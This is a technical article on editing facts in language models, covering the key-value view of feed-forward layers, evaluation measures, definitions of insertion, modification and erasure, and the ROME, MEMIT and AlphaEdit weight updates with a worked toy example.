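# Inserting, Modifying and Erasing Facts in Language Models

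## How language models hold facts and how the facts are changed

Knowledge editing means changing chosen facts in a trained language model while leaving the rest of its behaviour as it was. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its predictions depend on its weights, millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts on a large body of text and then leaves fixed. Some facts become outdated after training, for example when a government changes. The training text also contained errors, as well as information that nobody should be able to get out of the model, such as a private person's address. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, give the cost of retraining as the main reason for seeking a cheaper method.

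People who edit a language model's facts may want to add a fact it lacked (insertion), change an answer it already has (modification), or remove a fact without replacing it (erasure).

### Facts as predictions

A knowledge base stores facts as records, such as (Dante, born in, Florence), which an operator can look up, correct or delete. In a language model, which has no such records, a fact shows up as a high probability for one continuation of a text. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model assigned a probability of 0.923 to "Seattle" after the words "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the model's internal representation of "The Space Needle" reduced that probability to 0.001.

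Researchers write facts as knowledge bases do, as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). To test whether a model holds a triple, they turn the subject and relation into a prompt and check whether the model produces the object. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) defined a model as knowing a fact if it can fill the blank in a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___". They ranked the right word against a vocabulary of about 21,000 others. BERT, a model from 2018, did about as well as a knowledge base that standard software had extracted from text, but it did very poorly on some relations, especially those in which a subject can have several objects.

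The obvious weakness of this definition is that the result depends on the prompt's wording. Petroni and colleagues argued that a test with one fixed template gives a lower bound on the facts a model holds. A test can also overestimate them. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of the early work, reports that BERT sometimes produced the right word from surface cues, and that its accuracy dropped steeply when researchers added a negation or an irrelevant statement to the prompt. So saying that a model holds a fact means that it gives the right answer across many prompts, but not necessarily all of them.

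### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Without a table of facts, something in the weights must still make "Seattle" likely. The usual candidate is the feed-forward layer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. The two main parts of each layer are attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and the feed-forward layer (many papers call it the MLP), which then processes each position separately. Feed-forward layers make up about two-thirds of the weights in a typical transformer.

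Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way of reading them. A feed-forward layer consists of two matrices with a simple non-linear function *f* between them. Leaving out constant terms, its output for an input vector *x* is

FF(*x*) = *f*(*x*·*k*₁) *v*₁ + *f*(*x*·*k*₂) *v*₂ + … + *f*(*x*·*k*ₘ) *v*ₘ

Each key *k* comes from the first matrix and each value *v* from the second. The product *x*·*k* measures how well the input matches a key, and the layer adds more of the corresponding value to its output when the match is better. On this interpretation, the keys detect patterns in the text so far, and the values make the model more likely to predict the words that tend to follow those patterns.

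Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys in each layer. They sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key, often just a shared last word in the lower layers and more often a topic, such as television shows, in the upper layers. The evidence on values is weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the word that followed the text that most strongly activated its key in up to 3.5% of cases. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, so the link is real, but most values do not show it. The memories also act in combination. A typical input activated hundreds of them per layer, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top prediction differed from that of every memory in it. Even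 in the study that started the key-value view, then, a single fact is not stored in a single cell. The study also examined text patterns in general rather than facts in particular.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a technique called causal tracing to connect feed-forward layers to facts. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on a factual prompt and recorded its internal states. They ran it again with noise on the subject's name, which usually spoiled the answer. Then they repeated the noisy run while restoring a few of the recorded states, to see which ones brought the answer back. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 6.6 points, with the peak in the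 middle layers. Restoring attention outputs at that token recovered at most 1.6. They hypothesised that middle feed-forward layers take in a representation of the subject and output what the model has memorised about it, and that attention later carries this to the end of the prompt. They also treated a feed-forward layer's whole second matrix as the memory, rather than each neuron as a separate one, and most later editing methods do the same.

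Researchers disagree about how literally to take any of this. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) took a method that others had used to find "knowledge neurons", small groups of feed-forward neurons supposed to hold a given fact, and applied it to grammar. In BERT it identified one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". They also found that an edit to a fact often did not carry over when the same fact was stated in reverse or with a synonym. They conclude that the weights contain "token expression patterns", which should not be called knowledge. This is partly a disagreement about the word "knowledge". A mechanism that leads from "the capital of Canada" to "Ottawa" but not back again may still be a memory, even if it is a poor sort of knowledge.

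For 652 facts that GPT-J (6 billion weights) completed correctly, Hase and colleagues compared where causal tracing placed the fact with where editing worked. The correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13) at the layer editors normally choose for this model, and near zero at most other layers. The average editing score was 99% at the usual layer and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. If editing works at nearly any layer, a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. This bears on *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), which counts the editing studies as strong evidence that feed-forward layers store facts.

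A more recent challenge comes from *Darkness Visible* (2026), which reports a replication of the knowledge-neuron method that found much the same neurons whatever the fact was. Switching off the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 points on average. If those neurons stored the fact, the probability should have fallen. The paper's explanation is that they steer information arriving through attention. This result does not settle much on its own, because the replication covered only 20 prompts at a single layer and the original knowledge-neuron experiments found the opposite effect.

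The key-value view is best treated as a working model. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes it as "widely hypothesized", and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes it as one interpretation of the layer. An editing method that relies on this view requires only that writing a new key-value pair into a layer changes the model's answer, and this effect is well established.

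### Testing a change

*Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim of editing as altering a model's behaviour in one domain without harming its performance on other inputs. An edit needs several tests because a model can produce the new answer and still fail in other ways. One example of an edit is the change of government in the United States in January 2021, written as (United States, head of government, Donald Trump → Joe Biden). The answer the method has to produce, here "Joe Biden", is the edit target.

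| Question to the edited model | Wanted answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the head of government of the United States? | Joe Biden | Edit success |
| Who leads the United States? | Joe Biden | Edit success, on a paraphrase |
| Who is the First Lady of the United States? | Jill Biden | Portability |
| Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom? | The same as before the edit | Locality |

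Edit success is the share of questions about edited facts, including paraphrases, that get the requested answer. Many papers report it separately for the original wording ("reliability" or "efficacy") and for paraphrases ("generality" or "generalization"). The definition used here follows *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which counts an answer only if the edited model produces it. Other papers count an edit as successful if the new answer has become more probable than the old one. That test is easier to pass because a third answer can be more probable than both, so success rates from the two kinds of paper are not directly comparable.

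Portability is the degree to which the model's answers also reflect the consequences of an edit. Zhang and colleagues include questions that use another name for the subject ("America"), questions that need a further step of reasoning, such as who the First Lady is, and questions that reverse the fact ("Which country does Joe Biden lead?").

Locality, which some papers call specificity, is the degree to which answers to unrelated questions stay unchanged after an edit. The hardest cases are close neighbours of the edited fact, such as other facts about the United States or the same relation for other countries. Zhang and colleagues compare the edited model's answers with its own earlier ones, so a model that named the wrong British prime minister before the edit should give the same wrong answer afterwards. Some other papers score the unrelated answers against the truth, which gives much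 lower numbers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports 27% on one such test for GPT-J before any edits, so a low score need not mean that editing damaged the model.

Tests of removal need different data. Zhang and colleagues use a dataset with questions like "What is John Smith's address?", which the model has learned to answer with "1234 Oak Street". The forget set contains the questions whose answers the model should lose. The retain set contains questions whose answers it should keep, and serves to measure locality. The model should answer questions in the forget set with "I don't know". This is a refusal target, an edit target that stands for the absence of knowledge. A model that gives this answer no longer states the address but may still store it.

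### The methods

Fine-tuning is the simplest method. It continues ordinary training on a few texts that state the new fact. Unrestricted fine-tuning tends to damage other knowledge, so editing studies often limit it to one layer or cap the size of the weight change.

Locate-and-edit methods first identify layers that matter for recalling facts, usually by causal tracing, and then calculate a weight change directly instead of training over many steps. ROME, by Meng, Bau and colleagues, writes one new key-value pair into one feed-forward matrix. MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands at once and spreads them over several layers. *AlphaEdit*, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), removes the part of such a weight change that would alter the layer's output for a large sample of facts that should stay the same.

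A learned editor is a second network that produces weight changes for the language model. The best known is MEND, which converts the gradient (the direction in which fine-tuning on the new fact would push the weights) into a more targeted update.

Methods that use an external memory leave the original weights unchanged. SERAC stores the edits outside the model and uses a classifier to decide whether a question concerns one of them. If it does, a separate and usually smaller model answers. GRACE keeps a codebook of internal states, which it substitutes for the model's own when a question concerns an edit. WISE trains a copy of some feed-forward weights on the edits and sends each question to the copy or the original.

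A new fact can also be supplied in the prompt. In the simplest version, a sentence beginning "Imagine that" states the fact before the user's question. More elaborate systems retrieve the relevant fact from a store for each question. The model itself does not change, so the effect lasts only while the fact is in the prompt.

The last family of methods comes from machine unlearning, a separate field that tries to remove the influence of chosen training data or knowledge, ideally leaving the model as if it had never trained on it. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training updates on the forget set, the examples to be unlearned, making the old answers less likely. Preference training uses pairs of replies in which "I don't know" is marked as better than the old answer, and adjusts the weights until the model is more likely to refuse.

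Researchers have used most of these methods for more than one kind of request, and the same notation can describe them all. Wang and colleagues write every edit as a subject, a relation, and an old object with an arrow to a new one. A change of president has both an old and a new object. An event from after the end of training has no old object, and the removal of the private address has no new one. The surveys disagree about whether removal counts as editing. Wang and colleagues treat unlearning as a neighbouring problem whose methods do not suit editing, while Zhang and colleagues list erasure as one of the basic settings of knowledge editing, alongside insertion and modification. It therefore remains open whether adding, replacing and removing a fact are one task or three.

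## What insertion, modification and erasure mean, and cases that are hard to classify

Researchers define adding, replacing and removing a fact in several ways, and whether these are one task or three depends partly on the definitions. Zhang and colleagues define all three operations in one notation. An editing method is a function F that takes a model's weights θ and a requested change, and returns new weights θ′. A piece of knowledge is written k, and ∅ stands for the absence of knowledge.

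| Operation | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | θ′ = F(θ, {∅} → {k}) | A model from before ChatGPT existed learns its release date |
| Modification | θ′ = F(θ, {k} → {k′}) | The head of government of the United States changes from Donald Trump to Joe Biden |
| Erasure | θ′ = F(θ, {k} → {∅}) | A private person's address disappears from the model |

Zhang and colleagues divide modification into amendment and disruption, and use the same formula for both. Amendment replaces a wrong or outdated fact with a correct one. Disruption, which researchers often do in experiments, makes the model give a false answer, such as that the capital of France is London. Zhang and colleagues consider disruption harder, because the model starts out giving the false statement a lower probability than the true one. That reason should apply equally to an amendment when the model is confident of its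 mistake, because the correct statement then starts with the lower probability.

Every edit also has to satisfy a general condition:

θ′(k) ≠ θ(k), and θ′(j) = θ(j) for every other piece of knowledge j

Here θ(k) stands for the model's answers to questions about k. Those answers have to change, and its answers about any other j have to stay the same. Both requirements are imprecise. If a model used to give John Smith's address as 1234 Oak Street and now gives it as 12 Elm Street, it meets the requirement on k even if the request was to remove the address. The requirement on j, read literally, rules out portability, which Zhang and colleagues themselves test for.

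The symbol ∅ is harder to interpret, because none of a language model's outputs corresponds to it. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* that a database can return a blank when no record matches a query, whereas a language model always guesses. It assigns probabilities to possible continuations whether or not training gave it any information about the question. This matters little for insertion, because a tester only has to check whether the model now answers with k. But the goal of erasure is ∅, so someone first has to decide which outputs count as ∅, and researchers have proposed competing standards. Only modification has a definite answer both before and after the edit, which may be one reason it has attracted the most research.

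### Earlier and competing definitions

A database has separate commands for adding, changing and deleting a record. Language model researchers did not adopt these distinctions immediately, and they still do not use them consistently.

An early version of the distinction ranked the operations by difficulty. Verga, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Facts as Experts*, built a language model with an external memory of (subject, relation, object) triples from Wikidata, a public knowledge base that volunteers maintain. For each question, the model looks up the best-matching subject and relation in the memory and combines the stored object with the prediction from its weights. It also estimates the probability λ that the memory contains no relevant triple, and relies more on its weights when λ is higher.

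To test insertion, Verga and colleagues withheld the facts needed to answer the test questions during training, then added them to the model's memory as triples. Accuracy on FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions, rose from 38.7% to 48.0%, compared with 56.5% for a model that had access to all the facts from the start. To test replacement, they swapped the answer to every test question for a plausible alternative and changed the memory to match. The model gave the new answer to only 30% of the questions. According to Verga and colleagues, replacement worked less well because the new facts conflicted with what the weights already held, whereas the inserted facts were consistent with the training text.

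They call deletion an "even more difficult problem" and leave it to future work, so their ranking rests only on experiments with insertion and replacement. The design of their model suggests why deletion would be hard. Removing a triple from the memory is simple, but λ should then rise, and the model falls back on its weights, which may hold the same fact.

*Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (2021) sorts knowledge into three categories by comparing two collections of text. A model first trains on the older collection, D₀, and then continues training on the newer one, D₁. New knowledge appears in D₁ but not in D₀. Outdated knowledge is information on which the two collections conflict, such as the name of the US president. Time-invariant knowledge appears in D₀ and cannot conflict with anything in D₁. Each category has its own test of fill-in-the-blank sentences, with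 797 for new facts (plus an easier set of 11,177), 924 for updated facts and 17,474 for facts that should not change. No category covers facts that should be erased without being replaced. A private address in D₀ that nothing in D₁ contradicts could count as time-invariant, and a model would then score higher for keeping it.

*Carpe Diem* (2023), a later benchmark for continued training, adds that models should "forget or update" outdated information, without distinguishing between the two. It reports that models perform especially poorly on numbers and dates, and attributes this to the new value providing too weak a training signal to replace the old one.

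Cao and colleagues divide knowledge editing into replacing a fact, such as the name of the British prime minister, and removing one, such as private information. They discuss adding facts under "knowledge acquisition", alongside ordinary training.

Wang and colleagues define editing more narrowly, as replacement. Their edit (s, r, o → o*) requires a target object o* different from the old object o. The formal objective is to minimise a loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, o*. Erasure has no o*, so the loss is undefined unless a refusal serves as the target. The old object does not appear in the loss, so the same calculation works whether or not the model held an old fact. Insertion therefore fits this definition in practice, even though the notation includes an old object.

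*A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs* (Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues, 2025) defines an edit request as a question that the model currently gets wrong, together with the desired answer. A model can get an answer wrong because it holds an outdated fact or because it never learned the fact, so this definition does not distinguish insertion from modification.

Usage has not settled since then. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) uses a single operator for knowledge that someone wants to "insert, modify, or erase". *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) treats editing and unlearning as complementary ways to modify or remove knowledge. In *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), editing means replacing outdated or incorrect information. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective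 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines editing as revising a fact that the model's weights already encode, which leaves out both insertion and erasure. A success rate for "knowledge editing" can refer to different operations in different papers.

### What the model held before the edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, classify an edit by what the model encoded beforehand. A modification changes the object of a fact that the model already encodes, while an injection, their word for insertion, adds a fact that it does not. For example, editing a model to encode "Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami" is a modification if the model encodes Paris Saint-Germain as his team, and an insertion if it is a small model that never learned which team he plays for. A model trained on recent enough text needs no edit.

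On this view, neither the sentence alone nor a comparison of old and new text is enough to classify an edit. A fact can appear in the training text without the model learning it. Under the definitions in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, such a fact would be old, but for Cohen and colleagues it would still have to be inserted. Their approach is more useful for editing, because an editing method has to change the model as it is. However, the approach requires a way to find out which facts the model has learned.

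The usual way to test whether a model knows a fact is to prompt it for the object in several wordings. For their benchmark, Cohen and colleagues instead sampled 2,000 triples that had changed in Wikidata within 250 days after July 2022, and assumed that models trained earlier did not know these facts. For modifications, they took 1,000 random facts and gave each a false new object. They added another 1,000 facts about subjects whose Wikipedia pages had been among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month between 2020 and 2022, because models often know little about obscure subjects.

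These assumptions can fail. A triple that changed in Wikidata in 2022 may state a much older fact. If a model never learned anything about an obscure subject, an edit that the benchmark treats as a modification is an insertion. Cohen and colleagues checked each model's knowledge of related facts and discarded test questions that it could not answer before the edit. For the random facts, this left 33% of the questions with GPT-2 and 74% with GPT-3. For the popular subjects, it left 71% and 94%. The criteria they list do not include a check that the model held the edited fact itself, but the percentages indicate how much models differ in what they know before an edit.

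Prompting the model directly also produces errors. Cao and colleagues cite several studies that found the results inconsistent, inaccurate or unreliable. A correct answer can also be a lucky guess. A tester could ignore answers below some probability, but Cao and colleagues call this a naive solution to a problem that remains open. The threshold would also be arbitrary, and moving it would reclassify some modifications as insertions.

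Another approach is to train a small classifier to read the fact from the model's internal states, but the classifier may have learned the answer from its own training data. Some researchers have instead trained classifiers to tell new facts from contradictory ones, which more directly addresses whether an edit inserts or modifies a fact.

### What changes in a real knowledge base

CounterFact, the dataset that Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced with ROME, contains only replacements, 21,919 in total. Real updates are more varied. In *WikiFactDiff*, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2024) compared Wikidata as it stood on 4 January 2021 and on 27 February 2023. They chose the earlier date so that the new facts would not overlap with the Pile, a text collection used to train GPT-J and several other models.

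One method groups all triples with the same subject and relation, and marks each as new, obsolete or static. The combination of labels in a group determines the kind of update.

| Kind of update | Example | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New relation for an existing subject | Someone's date of death | 155,105 | 47.3% |
| Fact about a new subject | ChatGPT's release date | 132,857 | 40.5% |
| Additional object in a list | A team gains a member | 1,533 | 0.5% |
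| Replacement | Japan's population figure changes | 32,875 | 10.0% |
| Retirement without a successor | A player leaves a team | 2,798 | 0.9% |
| Other | Rarer combinations | 2,520 | 0.8% |

New relations, new subjects and additional objects are all insertions, and together they make up about 88% of the 327,688 updates. Replacements make up only a tenth. Ammar Khodja and colleagues kept only one in 14 of the updates to population figures for their experiments, because there were so many. This reduced the replacements from 32,875 to 10,412, which implies that about three-quarters of the original replacements were updates to population figures.

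The 88% may be too high. Ammar Khodja and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that a relation was new for an existing subject, because Wikidata may have lacked it in 2021. Their example is the population of an unknown village. If a model had learned an older figure from another text, the update would be a modification. For new subjects, they guard against this error by requiring a creation date after January 2021. New subjects and additional objects alone make up 41% of the updates, about four times the share of replacements.

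The counting method also raises the share of insertions. Each update covers one subject and one relation, so a new subject such as ChatGPT adds several updates. The totals also reflect what volunteers enter into Wikidata, and the operator of a language model may care about a different mix of updates.

In the same study, before any editing, GPT-J gave the new object a higher probability than the old one in 44.6% of the replacements, even though the new facts came after its training data. On average, the old object was only 1.4 percentage points more probable than the new one. The most likely explanation is that GPT-J had never firmly learned most of the old facts, or at least did not produce them in response to these prompts. If so, many updates that replace an object in Wikidata would insert a fact in GPT-J rather than modify one.

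### Hard cases

Suppose a model names Tyka Nelson as a sibling of the musician Prince, and someone wants to add a second sibling. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, the new name would replace the old one. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by distinguishing two kinds of relation. If a subject can have only one object, as with a date of birth, an insertion fills an empty place (∅ → o*). If it can have several, an insertion adds to a set ({o₁, …, oₙ} → {o₁, …, oₙ, o*}). Adding the second sibling is therefore an insertion, even though the model could already answer "Who is Prince's sibling?"

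An edit of this kind needs an additional test. Cohen and colleagues prompt the edited model for an object other than the new one, to check whether it can still name Tyka Nelson. There is a considerable risk that it can't, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one. If a method makes the new name nearly certain after "Prince's sibling is", it makes the old name less probable there.

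A list can also need several changes at once. In the data of Ammar Khodja and colleagues, the entry for Cristiano Ronaldo's teams marks Juventus as obsolete, Al-Nassr as new and the Portuguese national team as static. "Replacement" is a reasonable name for the change of club, but the edit must keep the national team in the list.

Withdrawing a population figure without a replacement raises a different problem. Ammar Khodja and colleagues write that removing Japan's population from a model without supplying the new value "does not make sense". A country has exactly one population at any time, so when the population changes, there is always a new value. However, a statistics office might withdraw a faulty figure before it has a better one. The model should then stop giving the old number, but its output should not imply that Japan has no population. This request is an erasure, and the symbol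 ∅ here means that an object exists but the model should not store it, as with a private address.

When a coach leaves a club that has not yet appointed another, ∅ means that there is no object. The model should be able to generate the true statement "The club has no coach", so the request adds a fact as well as retiring one.

The choice of subject also affects how to classify a coach's move between clubs. In the data of Ammar Khodja and colleagues, Vyacheslav Geraschenko has stopped coaching FC Smorgon and now coaches FC Dnepr Mogilev. If Geraschenko is the subject, the new club replaces the old one. If FC Smorgon is the subject, Geraschenko is no longer its coach, and the post may be vacant. If FC Dnepr Mogilev is the subject, the change is a modification if the model held the name of a previous coach and an insertion if it did not.

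However the triple is written, the change does not require the model to forget that Geraschenko once coached FC Smorgon. The 2,798 retirements in the dataset are facts that have gone out of date. A good model would keep most of them as history, so they are a poor measure of how often people want something erased. Comparing two versions of a knowledge base can also miss requests for erasure. John Smith may still live at 1234 Oak Street when he asks for his address to be removed, in which case the comparison would show no change.

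A weak guess is hard to classify because it looks like a fact in the model's output. Asked where an obscure person was born, a model might answer "Brooklyn" with a low probability and name another city when the wording changes. If someone then supplies the right city, Salehoof and colleagues would treat this like any other edit, since the current answer is wrong. By the definition of Cohen and colleagues it is an insertion, provided that the test of what the model knows does not count the guess as knowledge. Calling it an insertion is more informative, because if Verga and colleagues are right that contradiction makes replacement difficult, a weak guess should be easy to replace.

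If a model only guessed at someone's address, there is nothing to erase. A model that had completely lost a real address would probably keep guessing too, so if it still gives an address after an erasure, that does not show whether the erasure failed.

A model can also hold a false fact, and its being false does not determine which of the three operations is needed. If the model consistently names Frankfurt as the capital of Germany, changing the answer to Berlin is a modification, specifically an amendment. If Frankfurt was only a guess, the same correction is an insertion. If a model repeats a baseless rumour about who founded a company, and nobody knows the right answer, removing the rumour without replacing it with another name is an erasure.

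Some facts are true only until a certain date. Wikidata records that Elizabeth II was Head of the Commonwealth from 6 February 1952 to 8 September 2022. Ammar Khodja and colleagues used such dates to label triples as new or obsolete, but left them out of the triples themselves. A change of office-holder is a replacement if the triples are undated but an addition if they are dated, because the dated statement about Elizabeth II remains true and the one about her successor covers a later period.

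Salehoof and colleagues argue that updates of this kind should preserve the historical fact. They describe a benchmark, ATOKE, that tests edited models on both the current state and the earlier one. An edit that changes the answer to "Who is the Head of the Commonwealth?" is a modification. The answer to "Who was the Head of the Commonwealth in 1990?" should stay the same, so that question tests locality. A method that replaced the current answer by destroying the link between Elizabeth II and the office would pass on the first question and fail on the second. An erasure should remove the historical fact too, because a model that can still report that John Smith lived at 1234 Oak Street in 1990 retains some of the private information.

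## One weight update used to add, replace and remove a fact

Locate-and-edit methods add, replace and remove facts with the same calculation. They compute a change to the second matrix of a feed-forward layer so that the layer produces a new output for one subject. That output may represent an added fact, a replacement or no fact, but the side effects on other facts differ between the three cases.

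### The ROME update

In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues treat the layer's whole second matrix, W, as one memory. A key *k* is the full list of numbers that W multiplies, not the pattern of a single neuron, and its value is the layer's output, W*k*. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, ROME needs a key, a target value and some information about the keys of other subjects.

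The key, k*, represents the subject. ROME runs the model on 50 short texts, each a random opening of 2 to 10 tokens followed by "Space Needle", and averages the vectors at the last token of the name. The key doesn't depend on the relation, so all facts about the Space Needle share one key. Meng and colleagues note that the same fact stated in reverse, starting from the city, needs a separate edit.

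The target value, v*, represents the new fact. ROME finds it by gradient descent, searching for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when substituted for the layer's output at the last token of the subject. The search also penalises changes to the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing. The search changes no weights. The relation and the new object enter the edit only through v*.

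The covariance matrix, C, describes the keys that the edit should disturb as little as possible. If the columns of a matrix K are the keys of other text, then C = KKᵀ. A direction in which many keys have large components has a large weight in C. Nobody has a list of all the keys a model uses, so ROME estimates C once from a sample of Wikipedia text.

The update follows from a least-squares problem. Let V contain the values that belong to the old keys K. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made W the best fit to these pairs, meaning that it minimises the total squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

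W KKᵀ = V Kᵀ

The edited matrix W′ should still fit the old pairs as well as possible, but it must produce exactly v* for the key k*:

minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k* = v*

The standard way to include such a constraint is to add a Lagrange multiplier, here an unknown vector Λ. The condition for the minimum becomes

W′ KKᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ(k*)ᵀ

Subtracting the condition for W from the condition for W′ removes V and leaves (W′ − W)C = Λ(k*)ᵀ. Since C is symmetric, multiplying by its inverse gives

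W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The requirement that W′k* = v* then determines Λ, and the full update is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The factor v* − Wk* is the difference between the desired output and the layer's current output. The row vector (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ determines how much of this difference the update adds to the layer's output for other keys. The inverse makes the update weaker along directions shared by many old keys. A column vector multiplied by a row vector gives a matrix of rank one, hence the name "rank-one model editing".

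The result does not contain V, so an editor does not need to know what else the layer stores. The derivation also does not need to assume that training found the best fit, because minimising the change in the outputs for the old keys, ‖(W′ − W)K‖², under the same constraint gives the same formula.

The same formula applies whether or not the model already held a fact. Wk* may encode the old object if it did, and if the subject is new, Wk* is whatever the layer outputs for an unfamiliar name. In both cases the formula subtracts Wk* and puts v* in its place. Erasing a fact also requires a v*, and differs from replacing one only in which v* the editor chooses.

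### Many facts at once, and updates in free directions

MEMIT extends this calculation to thousands of facts. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues put the new keys into the columns of a matrix K₁ and their target values into V₁, and minimise the total squared error over old and new pairs together. With R = V₁ − WK₁ for the differences between wanted and current outputs, the change in the weights is

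Δ = R K₁ᵀ (λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C is an average over the sampled keys instead of a sum, which changes only its scale and would cancel out in ROME's formula. λ, typically 15,000, sets the weight of the old pairs relative to the new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, which is to preserve old associations while memorising new ones. ROME must match the target value exactly, while MEMIT only has to approximate it, so a MEMIT edit can fall short of its target if it conflicts with other keys.

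MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds the internal state at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. Layer 3 then contributes a sixth of the difference between that state and the current one, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 contributes the rest. MEMIT recalculates the internal states after each step because changing one layer alters the inputs of the layers above it.

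Each request to MEMIT consists of a subject, a relation and a new object, with no field for an old one. A batch cannot contain two requests with the same subject and relation but different objects. This rule prevents contradictory requests, but it also prevents adding two siblings of the same person in one batch.

Since MEMIT trades errors on old keys against errors on new ones, some damage to old facts is part of its solution. Fang and colleagues argue that editors usually give the new facts too much weight, and that the damage accumulates over successive edits. Their method, AlphaEdit, allows changes only in directions that the preserved facts do not use. Let K₀ contain the keys of the facts to preserve, which in practice come from 100,000 randomly selected Wikipedia triples. A direction is free if none of these keys has a component along it. The matrix P projects onto the free directions,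 so PK₀ = 0. Any change of the form ΔP then leaves the outputs for the preserved keys as they were:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀

To find P, AlphaEdit calculates the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are a set of perpendicular directions. Each has an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the preserved keys use it, and AlphaEdit keeps the directions whose eigenvalues are close to zero. It then fits the new facts within those directions. Two penalties restrain the update, one on its size and one on changes to the outputs for earlier edits, whose keys are the columns of Kₚ. The result is

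ΔP = R K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. P does not depend on the new facts, so AlphaEdit has to calculate it only once.

The protection is exact only if the eigenvalues are zero. In practice they seldom are, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as free if its eigenvalue is at most 0.01. The protection also covers only the sampled keys, and a fact outside the sample may use a direction counted as free. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main editing scores on the three original models. After 2,000 edits, however, Llama 3 8B passed 69% of tests on neighbouring subjects, down from 89%. Performance held through 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven on newer models.

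ROME and MEMIT have an explicit mechanism for preserving other facts, the matrix C. Suresh and Hariharan leave C out of their versions of the two formulas and also write that the methods have no such mechanism. C balances old facts against new ones, whereas AlphaEdit's projection is a hard constraint on the sampled keys.

### A toy example

This example uses invented numbers and a layer far smaller than a real one. The layer maps a key of three numbers to an output of two, where (1, 0) stands for Paris and (0, 1) for Rome. Subject A has the key (1, 0, 0) and subject B has the key (0, 1, 0). The rows of W are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the layer outputs Paris for A and Rome for B. A new subject, N, has the key (0.6, 0, 0.8), which overlaps with A's. Before any edit, the output for N is (0.6, 0), a weak preference for Paris that comes only from the overlap.

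For simplicity, C is the identity matrix, which treats all three directions as equally used. To add the fact "N: Rome", ROME subtracts the current output from the target, which gives (−0.6, 1). The denominator is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the update is the column (−0.6, 1) multiplied by the row (0.6, 0, 0.8). The table shows the results of this edit and three others, each starting from the original W.

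| Edit | Rows of W′ | Output for A | Output for B | Output for N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0) |
| Add "N: Rome" | (0.64, 0, −0.48) and (0.6, 1, 0.8) | (0.64, 0.6) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Add "N: Rome" in the free direction only | (1, 0, −0.75) and (0, 1, 1.25) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Replace A's answer by Rome | (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.6) |
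| Erase A with a zero target | (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

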